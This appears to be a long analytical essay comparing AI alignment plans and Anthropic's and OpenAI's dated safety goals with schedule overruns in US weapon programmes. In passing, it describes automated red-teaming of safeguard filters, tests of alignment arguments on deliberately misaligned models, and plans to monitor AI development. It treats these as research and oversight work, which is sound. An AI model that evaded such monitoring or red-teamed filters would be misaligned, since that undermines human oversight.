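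Wentworth and a colleague then spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the project that *The Plan − 2024 Update* calls it a "pretty major mistake". By then Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon find a paradigm, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. The pair estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be basically on track. Taken literally, this means that at their existing pace the remaining work would take three to four times the time they had left.

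They made progress. A mathematical result from late 2023 largely fixed the earlier theory's inability to handle approximations, and Wentworth said in 2024 that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. But *The Plan − 2025 Update* described the main task as finding the next "foothold", and they did not yet know what it would look like. The update gave no new odds or date. One reader commented that their progress seemed too slow to match their own beliefs about how close they were.

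### How the plans changed

When a weapon programme falls behind, officials usually give it a later date. No one seems to have done that for these three plans or for superalignment. The people running them changed the goal, changed the method or stopped. Schedule growth can't be calculated for any of the four because none has a finish date, and a search for announced delays would find almost none.

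Wentworth and MIRI were more open about their difficulties than the two companies. Wentworth published lower odds over time, and MIRI called its project a failure and skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans first. MIRI had already received more than $6 million that year, which made this easier, but few organisations volunteer such news to their donors. Anthropic's team has explained its new priorities clearly but has not said what they mean for 2027. OpenAI announced a new date for a similar system without mentioning the old date.

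A change of goal can be good news if the researchers have learned that the old goal was a mistake. How much it matters to someone who relied on the date depends on whether the new goal would also have satisfied them. An AI that reliably accepts correction might well satisfy someone who was counting on Wentworth's original plan. If they were counting on Anthropic to detect most problems in advance, better investigations of misbehaviour would only partly satisfy them.

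All four deadlines depend on when somebody expects powerful AI to arrive, much as the dates of some weapon programmes depend on when the old equipment is due to be retired. Amodei and Wentworth also estimated how long the work itself would take, although Wentworth did not publish a figure for the whole plan until a year later.

Four plans are not a track record for the field. No complete list of alignment plans exists, and these four are well known because a large company announced them or because the people who made them wrote about them unusually frankly. The true record could be worse, because teams that quietly dropped their plans left nothing to count, or better, because modest successes attract little attention. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one of its safety roadmap's goals almost three months early, which few people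 outside the field will have noticed.

The sample is also tiny. Even if all four plans end up missing their goals, the success rate for such plans could still be one in three. At that rate, four plans picked at random would all fail about 20 percent of the time.

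## Have shorter, dated safety goals been met?

The companies that set shorter, dated safety goals say they have mostly met them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of safety goals with dates, most of them less than a year away. It has since declared six complete and dropped one. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, which was the target month it had set in October 2025. These goals are far smaller than solving alignment, though, and the one Anthropic dropped was the only one it had filed under alignment.

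### From commitments to goals

Anthropic published its list, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, while it was backing away from firmer promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has set out how it will handle catastrophic risks since 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

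Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic feared falling behind less careful competitors if it paused alone. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", so they are targets. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will push its departments to cooperate on work that can conflict with commercial priorities. It also promised to try not to weaken goals just because it could not meet them. Some of the dates are also partly forecasts, because Anthropic stated high or moderate confidence in meeting them, though without percentages.

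### The record so far

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old versions, dates the first goals to 19 February 2026. The table combines the archive with the current Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October. Anthropic judged every outcome itself.

| Goal | Set in | First date | Revised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete by 2 April |
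| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete on 29 March |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | February | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | February | 1 October 2026 | None | Partly carried out, retired on 19 October |
| Build world-class internal red-teaming | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
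| Automate investigations of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the board | February | 1 July 2027 | None | Open, with two areas added in October |
| Moonshot: Phase 1 of an extreme-security prototype | April | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", physical controls left aside |
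| Moonshot: prototype that proves which model wrote an output | April | 30 September 2026 | None | Complete on 30 September |
| Propose a policy on embedded outside evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

Some of the goals were very small, which makes six completions out of seven less impressive. One goal was to choose one to three projects and start them. Another was to write a report that outsiders cannot read. Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving.

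The policy goal was more substantial. Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as the promised roadmap, and took until October to replace the goal with two new ones. One of these would be almost impossible to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

The red-teaming goal is the most convincing success. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic uses AI filters to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. Its goal was to have an internal method that did at least as well as all those outsiders combined.

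It built an automated system and gave it the same eight questions the outsiders had faced, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic had said in advance how it would judge this goal, and was only moderately confident of meeting it. The work took 229 days instead of the planned 316, a growth factor of 0.72. However, the comparison Anthropic described covered only biological weapons, but the goal also included chemical weapons.

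### The one date that moved

The moonshot projects explore ways to protect Anthropic's models from the world's best-resourced attackers. One is a study of what the company's key work would look like under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside world. Phase 1 was to list the components this would need and make a first analysis of costs and timelines.

Anthropic set the Phase 1 date on 2 April, which allowed 43 days. On 5 May, ten days before the work was due, it moved the date to 30 September, and it reported finishing on that day. Phase 1 therefore took 181 days:

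181 / 43 = 4.2.

The growth factor is 1 when measured from the revised schedule, because rebaselining removes the earlier delay from the calculation. If a plan is very short, even a modest delay can easily produce a factor of 4.2. The actual delay was four and a half months.

Anthropic said it had moved the resources to its broader security goal, where it thought they would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This may have been too pessimistic, since by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

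In October Anthropic wrote that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments, which is more than Phase 1 required. But it had not focused on physical security, which it had also intended to simulate. The goal was probably met if it covered only Phase 1, but not if it covered the whole project.

In the May version of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) gave the revised date as 15 September at the top of the goal but as 30 September in the list of changes. In late July, it corrected the 15 September date as a typing error. Anyone who had copied only the date at the top would have mistaken the correction for a second delay.

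### The alignment goal

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's description of what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and what principles it hopes Claude will follow. The goal due on 1 October was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", but it did not require Claude to follow the constitution reliably. Anthropic did hope that serious violations would become rare in real use, but it treated that as a long-term goal and gave it no date. What it promised by October was a set of procedures, and it reported mixed results:

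- It kept the public constitution up to date.
- It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely.
- It included evidence from interpretability in the safety assessments of all its recent models.
- It tested its arguments for Claude's alignment on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.

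Dropping a check that finds nothing is reasonable if the check reliably detects problems when they exist. This one relied on Claude itself to detect conflicts, so an empty result might also mean that Claude had missed them.

Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor guide to the results. It was highly confident about the assessment work that did not involve interpretability and only moderately confident about the work that did. It reports that interpretability became an important part of its assessments and that the general testing fell short.

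On 19 October, 18 days after the goal was due, Anthropic retired it "in its current form" while considering which goals would be most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more on this but gave no date. The remaining commitment is a standing rule to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Until July, the 90 days had run from "relevant internal updates". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the 90 days can now start later, because Anthropic may revise the text well before it deploys a model trained on it.

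The Roadmap now has dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but none for alignment. As with the longer plans, Anthropic changed the goal and never announced a later date.

The timing matters because Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by the time AI systems could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that its threshold for this had been met. It based this judgment on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself. If this judgment is right, the threshold was met before Anthropic had finished its monitoring of AI development or its automated attack investigations, and after it had retired its alignment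 goal. Anthropic could still meet the deadlines for both unfinished goals, but it would do so after the event they were meant to precede.

### Who does the grading?

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that Anthropic could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. This is a good idea, but OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute shows that such a commitment means little if nobody defines how to measure it.

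They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but they became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest goal to a commitment the company would not keep. They also thought concrete near-term goals made Anthropic's plans easier to assess.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that soft goals are fine alongside hard commitments, but that Anthropic no longer had any hard commitments. He also thought Anthropic's planned safeguards for automated research missed the central danger, that AI capabilities could increase very rapidly. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every date on the Roadmap and still be unprepared.

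The dispute was still going on in October, when Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had complained that the new policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility makes Anthropic's promise not to weaken its goals hard to check. The company attributed the Phase 1 delay to a choice of priorities, which may well be true. But a team struggling with one task can nearly always find another that looks more urgent, and outsiders cannot tell whether a delay reflects priorities or difficulty with the task.

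An outside grader might reach a different answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to private data when it examined Anthropic's August report on the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was below the threshold factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

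Outside grading also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

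Outside experts may soon assess progress on some of the Roadmap's goals. Under the February policy, once Anthropic reaches the automated research threshold, its risk reports should cover the moonshot projects, internal monitoring, alignment assessments and red-teaming, and at least one disinterested outside expert should review the reports.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave dates for two systems: an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It was unclear whether these dates were targets or forecasts. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling the first date "plausible", while TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as calling the second "our goal". The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was making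 a "very specific prediction".

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Under its definition, an intern is a system that can handle clearly specified work while people direct it, even when the same work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, and that the evidence was mostly about spending and volume. Several of the figures do fit that description. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, which measures spending rather than results. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledged that they also had much more compute.

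The best-known figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, compares how long OpenAI's agents ran with how long people worked. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, so the figure is easy to misread as a measure of output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output".

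Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI found that they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, an AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, but that is little evidence about tasks that take a few days, which the definition includes.

Researchers also asked their colleagues for less technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them. People would probably have kept coming if the agents' advice had been bad.

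OpenAI probably met its goal in the ordinary sense of the word "intern". The system needs help, but so do human interns. In July 2026 OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is not a neutral judge, but he knows what interns do.

It is less clear that OpenAI met the goal as people understood it in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the intern was supposed to significantly accelerate human research, but the 2026 definition does not require acceleration. OpenAI wrote that many of its staff had the impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but warned that the overall pace of research probably would not keep up with its figures.

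The goal for March 2028 could be even harder to judge. In 2025 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to define a "true automated AI researcher". The Decoder described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects, whereas OpenAI's September statement describes one that "can work under human supervision". Supervision may well be safer, but OpenAI could meet the newer description without meeting the older one.

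OpenAI might also miss that date for a good reason. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But restrictions on one model may cause less delay than they seem to. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power used to train Astra fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

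### Building something or aligning a model

All seven finished goals, six from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, were to choose, write or build something. Only Phase 1 finished more than about a week after its first target date. The one goal filed under alignment ended without a clear result.

This pattern is unsurprising, because a company can usually tell when it has built a prototype and tends to promise one when it already has an idea of how to build it. Anthropic, for example, had "a technical path in mind" for its red-teaming system. Nobody has a comparable path to a model that stays aligned when it is not being watched, and it is hard to say what would count as having built one.

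But one alignment goal is very little evidence, and this one was unusual because it mostly required Anthropic to follow procedures within its control. Its retirement suggests that Anthropic had trouble finding an alignment goal worth setting a deadline for, not that aligning a model takes longer than planned. The superalignment plan and Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal also fit the pattern, but they allowed far more time than any of the finished goals, so their length may explain their troubles just as well as their subject does.

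The next goals to fall due are both Anthropic's. It aims to build automated attack investigations and monitoring of AI development by 1 January 2027.

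## How late do weapon programmes run?

A typical major US weapon programme takes about 15 percent longer than its first official schedule allowed. The average overrun is about 31 percent, because a minority of programmes run extremely late. Neither figure includes cancelled programmes. Researchers have compared the planned and actual dates of weapon programmes since the 1950s, but AI developers have set too few dated research goals for anyone to calculate similar averages.

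### The early studies

In 1959 two researchers at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, compared early predictions with the dates on which ten new weapon systems became operational. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, reported that all ten were late. On average they arrived two years late and took 1.5 times as long as predicted, with a range of 1.1 to 2.5 times. The worst system was predicted to take a little over three years and took more than eight, making it five years late.

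Ten systems is a small sample, and the records were messy. But where the dates were unclear, Marshall and Meckling chose those that gave the smallest reasonable delay, and they noted that studies of many more systems had found similar delays. They looked only at projects that turned ideas already tested in experiments into usable equipment. They left out exploratory research, such as the development of the first transistor, but not because they thought it easier to predict.

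Programmes in the 1960s seem to have done much better. Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971), in *System Acquisition Strategies*, collected data on 24 major systems and subsystems from that decade and found that schedules slipped by about 15 percent on average. Some of this improvement may come from how they measured it. Marshall and Meckling often had to choose among several early estimates, whereas Perry and colleagues looked for estimates that were valid when the Pentagon approved the start of development. They also counted slips in intermediate milestones, not just in the first delivery.

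The programmes of the 1960s were also less ambitious. The average rating for the technical advance sought, on a scale from 1 to 20, fell from 12.2 in the 1950s to 8.9 in the 1960s. After allowing for this and for programme length, Perry and colleagues found no significant difference between the decades in the size of cost overruns. That test concerned costs, but the same explanation could easily apply to schedules, and the Pentagon may have become more punctual mainly by attempting easier programmes.

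Researchers disagree about whether late programmes also tend to go over budget. Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The weapons acquisition process*, drew on detailed histories of twelve weapon programmes and seven commercial products. According to Williamson (2014), in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, they found a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns in weapon programmes (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, found no relationship in RAND's data. Dwyer did find one in a larger set of programmes, but she could not tell whether one causes the other or something else causes both. A project within its budget may therefore still be heading for a long delay.

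Drezner and Smith also reported that development times had apparently lengthened over the decades, though they varied widely within each decade. The length of the original plan was not strongly associated with how the schedule turned out, and some programmes with fairly short plans did well. A short plan may be reasonable because the job is small.

Williamson's own figures come from a 1994 RAND database. Of the 108 programmes with usable schedule data, 60 percent finished late or expected to, just under a third were on time, and 8 percent were early. Mean schedule growth was 18 percent and the median was 8 percent. These fairly encouraging figures exclude more than half of the 244 programmes in the database, which had no usable schedule data. Among the 67 programmes with complete records for everything Williamson wanted to study, median schedule growth was almost 15 percent, nearly double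 the median for the 108.

### The largest study

Dwyer combined RAND's database with the Pentagon's own, which let her study more than 200 programmes begun since the early 1960s. Where possible, she split a programme into separate versions, so an aircraft and a later upgrade of it could count as two entries. She left out programmes that lacked the necessary dates or whose data looked wrong. One excluded programme had a predicted duration of zero, and another had stopped filing reports years before it reached initial operational capability (IOC).

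Some of her choices probably make the record look better than it was. When the estimate from the start of development was missing, she used the one from the start of production, which managers make later and with more knowledge. She did this to avoid discarding data, and acknowledged that it could make the results too optimistic.

The programmes in her main analysis took a mean of 6.9 years and a median of 6.6 years to get from their official start to initial operational capability (IOC). Their schedules grew by a mean of 31.3 percent and a median of 15.4 percent. Some programmes were still under way, so for those she had to use the finish date expected at the time.

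The mean and median cycle times are nearly equal, but the mean schedule growth is twice the median. This happens when most delays are moderate and a few are very large. For example, if ten programmes had schedule growth of 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 55 and 150 percent, the median would be 15 percent and the mean 31 percent, close to Dwyer's figures. The last programme accounts for almost half of the total delay, and without it the mean would be 18 percent.

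A programme planned to take four years would finish about seven months late with the median growth and about 15 months late with the mean. The worst programme in the invented group of ten would finish six years late. That is schedule growth of 150 percent, which was also the largest in Williamson's data on real programmes. In every category that Dwyer examined, the slowest programme took more than twice as long as the median one.

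The ten systems of the 1950s, by contrast, had a median growth factor of 1.5, the same as their mean, so long delays were normal. The Pentagon may later have got better at predicting ordinary programmes but not much better at avoiding disasters. This is little more than a guess, because there are only ten systems and their predictions may have been made at an earlier stage of the work.

Dwyer advises reformers not to redesign the whole system because of its worst programmes. This is reasonable for a department that runs dozens of programmes and can offset a disaster against several that went well. Someone who depends on a single programme has a harder problem, because they can't know whether it will be the one that takes two and a half times as long as planned.

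Satellites took significantly longer than other systems to reach initial operational capability (IOC) and had the highest schedule growth. The difference in schedule growth narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance: a gap that large would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time if satellites were no different from other systems. In a model that accounted for several factors at once, Dwyer found that satellites had more schedule growth than aircraft.

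The type of programme mattered more than which service ran it. Dwyer found no significant differences between the Army, Navy and Air Force in speed or schedule growth. Programmes that began at milestone C, which are often upgrades, reached IOC significantly faster than those that began at milestone B.

Weapon programmes are not obviously slower than comparable civilian ones, either. Dwyer found that military aircraft took 6.6 years on average to develop, while the time for commercial aircraft had risen from about four years to about seven since 1965. The comparison is rough, because she had to assume that companies define the start and end of a project as the Pentagon does. But it suggests that the average programme takes several years because complicated machines take that long to develop. The slowest military programmes took far longer than anything in the civilian figures.

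### Are the delays getting worse?

Dwyer found no significant trend since the 1960s in the cycle time or schedule growth of completed programmes. Programmes still under way were expected to take significantly longer than the completed ones had, and she suggested that the Pentagon might have more extreme cases than it used to.

Some of this difference would appear even if nothing had changed. A programme that began in 2008 and was still unfinished in 2019 is slow by definition, because the quick ones had already finished and been counted as completed. The same effect makes the flat trend less reassuring, since recent programmes can be counted as completed only if they finished quickly.

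Tate largely avoided this problem by arranging programmes by the year they reached IOC instead of the year they began. He still found no trend in cycle times, with the median staying at roughly eight years since the late 1980s. Schedule growth was also flat overall, but it was increasing for space systems and for command and communications systems. Programmes with exceptionally long delays were also becoming more common. The programmes with the largest procurement budgets were taking longer, which may be why so many people in Washington believed that all programmes were taking longer.

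### Seven years or twelve?

The most recent official figures look much worse than Dwyer's. In July 2026 GAO examined 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability (IOC) took an average of 132 months (11 years) to do so. Another 17 had not reached it yet and were expected to take 149 months (more than 12 years). The remaining 15 had either no date to report or a classified one.

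Much of the gap between the 2020 figure of seven years and the 2026 figure of twelve probably comes from differences in what each study counted, so the two figures don't show that weapon programmes slowed by that much.

- **When the clock starts.** Dwyer measured from milestone B or C, even when she had an earlier date. GAO measures from what it calls programme start, which can be earlier. This matters most for programmes that began on the middle tier of acquisition (MTA), a fast track that Congress created in 2015 for prototypes and equipment that should take no more than five years. Suppose a programme spends five years building prototypes on the fast track, passes milestone B and reaches IOC six years later. GAO would count 11 years, while Dwyer's method would give six. Her data can have included very few such programmes, because the fast track was so new.
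- **What counts as a programme.** Dwyer's practice of splitting programmes into versions adds many upgrades to her sample. Upgrades tend to be quick, so they lower the average.
- **Which programmes are in the sample.** Dwyer included programmes from more than five decades, many of which finished long ago. GAO took a snapshot of the Pentagon's current portfolio, and a snapshot catches long programmes more often than short ones. In the same way, somebody who visits a hospital on a random day will meet more long-stay patients than the admissions records would suggest.

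It is hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap, some of which may be real given Tate's finding about the most expensive programmes. Both averages measure how long programmes take, not how late they finish. Cycle times are useful for estimating how long a large weapon takes to build, but adjusting a stated date requires the figures for schedule growth.

The 149-month average is also the programmes' own forecast, and GAO expects it to rise. It excludes the six programmes with no current date. If those six took 15 years each, the average would rise to 157 months.

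### Final dates that do not move

In its 2025 review, GAO found that six programmes had officially delayed IOC by more than a year. In 2026 it found only two. The Pentagon would appear to have become more punctual if only official delays were counted.

But that count leaves out the eight programmes whose earlier tests, reviews or production decisions had slipped. Suppose a programme plans to begin a year of realistic testing in January 2028 and to reach IOC in January 2029. If the equipment is nine months late for the tests and the IOC date stays the same, the testers have three months to do a year's work, and there is hardly any time to fix the faults they find.

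A programme can keep its final date unchanged in good faith, since the original plan may have included some slack or the testers may be able to run several tests at once. But slack is limited, and many of the programmes in GAO's review had already delayed initial operational capability at least once. GAO considers further delays likely.

Official dates can understate the delay that a programme's managers expect. The initial operational capability (IOC) date for the Navy's Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, has moved by only six months, but the programme estimates that the first submarine will be at least 18 months later than the contract requires.

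Managers have some reason to wait before announcing a new date, because they may not yet know what it should be. Announcing a six-month delay and then another of a year would be embarrassing, and possibly less useful than one good estimate. For an outsider, though, a missed earlier milestone, such as a test, is better evidence of a programme's current state than the IOC date, which may be a prediction that nobody has updated.

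### Programmes that never deliver

The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was meant to be the new ground system for controlling GPS satellites. By late 2025 it had taken more than 13 years and cost more than $7 billion, and the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended that the Pentagon cancel it. In March 2026 the Pentagon had still not decided, but GAO counted OCX among three programmes that had ended or were awaiting termination because of development problems they could not overcome.

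GAO had warned of problems in 2019, when it found that the OCX programme was not acting on feedback from the people who would use the system. The list of unresolved problems was growing, and some threatened to delay OCX further or make it unsuitable for operations. GAO said the programme would benefit from refining its requirements and deciding which capabilities users needed most.

OCX also shows how a cancellation can lower the average time that programmes appear to take. It had been in development since 2012 or earlier, so a researcher in 2020 could have included it as a slow programme, using its expected finish date at the time. A researcher who repeated the study after a cancellation, and left out cancelled programmes as Dwyer did, would drop it. Suppose nine programmes take seven years each and a tenth is expected to take 15. The average is 7.8 years. If the Pentagon cancels the tenth,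 the average falls to seven, although the other nine finish no sooner.

The Pentagon cancelled almost a fifth of the programmes that McNicol, Burns and Wu examined, which is enough to affect estimates of the typical delay. At that rate, 19 of every 100 programmes are cancelled and 81 finish. If all 100 are ranked from the most punctual to the latest, with the cancelled ones last because they never arrive, the programme in the middle ran later than about 60 percent of the finishers. The median delay across all the programmes the Pentagon starts is therefore longer than the median among those it completes. The mean delay across all programmes can't be calculated, because a cancelled programme has no finite delay.

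Counting cancelled programmes also lowers the chance of getting a system on time. About 40 percent of the programmes in Williamson's data were on time or early. If that rate applies to programmes that aren't cancelled, and a fifth are cancelled, about 32 percent of all programmes deliver by the planned date. This is a rough calculation from two different samples, and Williamson's may include some programmes that the Pentagon later cancelled.

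The Army's experience was worse. Tate cites a 2011 Army review for the claim that only about a quarter of the service's spending on development and testing between 1995 and 2009 went to programmes that delivered usable equipment. Some of the other programmes may have been unfinished instead of cancelled, and a failed programme can leave behind useful technology. The rest of the money was therefore not necessarily wasted, but Army units waiting for the equipment still had to do without it.

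Tate argued that if the Pentagon cancels a system because it would be obsolete on arrival, researchers should include its expected duration in the statistics, since the problem was that it took too long. He thought that few if any of the major programmes cancelled since 2000 were cancelled for that reason alone. In most cases where officials blamed obsolescence, the system was also technically infeasible or unaffordable.

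The reasons for ending a programme are often hard to separate. When the Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, its memorandum referred to getting rid of obsolete systems and ineffective or redundant programmes. GAO attributes the decision to development problems that had greatly extended the schedule. Both could be true, because a vehicle that arrives years late is more likely to be obsolete.

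A programme can also deliver only a fraction of what it promised. In November 2025, after years of trouble with an unstable design, the Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate from 20 ships to two, and by March 2026 it was reviewing those two as well. If one of them enters service, a researcher could record that date and count the programme as finished. Smaller cuts are common. Williamson found that about 55 percent of programmes ended up with fewer units than the Pentagon had planned at milestone B. A statistic that measures only the time to first use would miss these cuts.

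When one programme fails, the military often starts another to meet the same need, and the schedule starts over. The Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985, with a programme called Comanche. According to Tate, the Army was still trying in 2016.

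## Why do weapon programmes run late?

The best-supported explanation is that the Pentagon often commits to a schedule before the technology is ready. The services that want a weapon also have reasons to promise early delivery, and planners tend to be too optimistic even when they gain nothing from it. Most late programmes have several of these problems, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay each one causes.

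Experts have offered explanations for these delays since the 1960s. Riposo (2014), in *Prolonged cycle times and schedule growth in defense acquisition*, sorted them into three groups: technical risk that is hard to manage, initial expectations that were hard to meet, and unstable funding. Their most common advice was to reduce technical risk. Riposo did not assess the strength of the evidence for these claims, so the review shows which explanations are popular but not which are right.

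### Immature technology

When planners set a schedule, they assume that each part will be ready when the next team needs it. If one part depends on an unsolved technical problem, nobody knows when it will be ready, but they still set dates for everything that depends on it.

The Navy took this risk with a new radar for its destroyers. According to *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times* (Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues, 2015), the radar needed gallium nitride chips because older chips could not provide enough power and sensitivity in the space available on the ship. Each radar would use several thousand chip modules, and the technology was not yet available when the programme began. The shipyard needed the radar by a fixed date, and a late radar could have caused an expensive delay to the ship. If the chips had turned out weaker than expected, the engineers might have needed more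 of them, which would have taken more space and electricity, and the ship's designers might have had to redo some of their work.

The Pentagon reduced the risk by paying for early work on the chips alongside the radar programme. Van Atta and colleagues contrast this with an Army system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, whose managers apparently did too little early work on its technology. Neither system was in use yet, so it was too early to say whether the Navy's schedule would hold.

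The clearest measurements come from spacecraft. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, studied 28 NASA programmes. They gave each programme a single technology readiness level (TRL) at its start by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost. They rounded the average down because they expected the least mature components to cause most of the delay. The last column of the table applies the average slippage they found to a hypothetical four-year plan.

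| TRL at programme start | Average schedule growth | Average outcome of a four-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 7.1 years |
| 5 | 57% | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 years |
| 7 | 19% | 4.8 years |
| 8 | 7% | 4.3 years |

Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, and it implies that each extra level cuts the expected growth by about 43 percent. The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but it is a fit to only five averages, so it does not show that the starting level can predict how late a single programme will be. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. A second curve, fitted to the most delayed programme at each level, falls from about 210 percent growth at level 4 to about 21 percent at level 8. Immature technology therefore makes a very long delay possible but not certain. Dubos and colleagues guessed that the punctual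 programmes at levels 4 and 5 had allowed plenty of spare time in their plans, but they had no data to check this.

Each level had only about six programmes, so the sharp drop between levels 5 and 6 could be partly due to chance. Programmes that start with unproven technology may also be more complex or have less experienced managers, and either could cause some of the delay. No programme in the sample began below level 4.

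GAO found a similar pattern in the costs of weapon programmes. In a 2006 review of 52 programmes, it calculated that development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent in programmes that began with immature technology and 4.8 percent in those that began with mature technology. In its 2007 review, *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO put the increases at 32.3 and 2.6 percent, but this second comparison adds little because GAO reviews many of the same programmes every year. GAO also concluded in 2007 that programmes with immature technology take longer. The cost figures can't show how much longer, though, because researchers disagree about whether cost overruns and delays go together.

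Immature technology was common enough to matter, since only 16 percent of the systems in the 2007 review had fully mature technology when development began.

Dwyer's data fit this explanation less well. She treated programmes that start at milestone C, many of them upgrades, as technically more mature, but found no significant difference in schedule growth between them and programmes that started at milestone B. This is a crude test, because programmes that start at milestone B can differ widely in how mature their technology is. The result is still a reason not to assume that the spacecraft figures apply to all weapons.

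The Pentagon's testing office examined 115 delayed programmes and found that performance problems discovered in testing contributed to the delay in 87 of them. Van Atta and colleagues thought it reasonable, though unconfirmed, that many of these problems began with the choice of technology. However, the figure of 87 has no comparison group. If testers also find performance problems in three-quarters of the programmes that finish on time, such problems do not explain much of the difference between late and on-time programmes.

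### Selling the programme

The Army, Navy and Air Force compete for money to develop new weapons. A weapon promised in six years is easier to approve than one promised in ten, especially if the threat it is meant to counter already exists. By the time a delay becomes obvious, the Pentagon may have spent so much that it is reluctant to cancel the programme.

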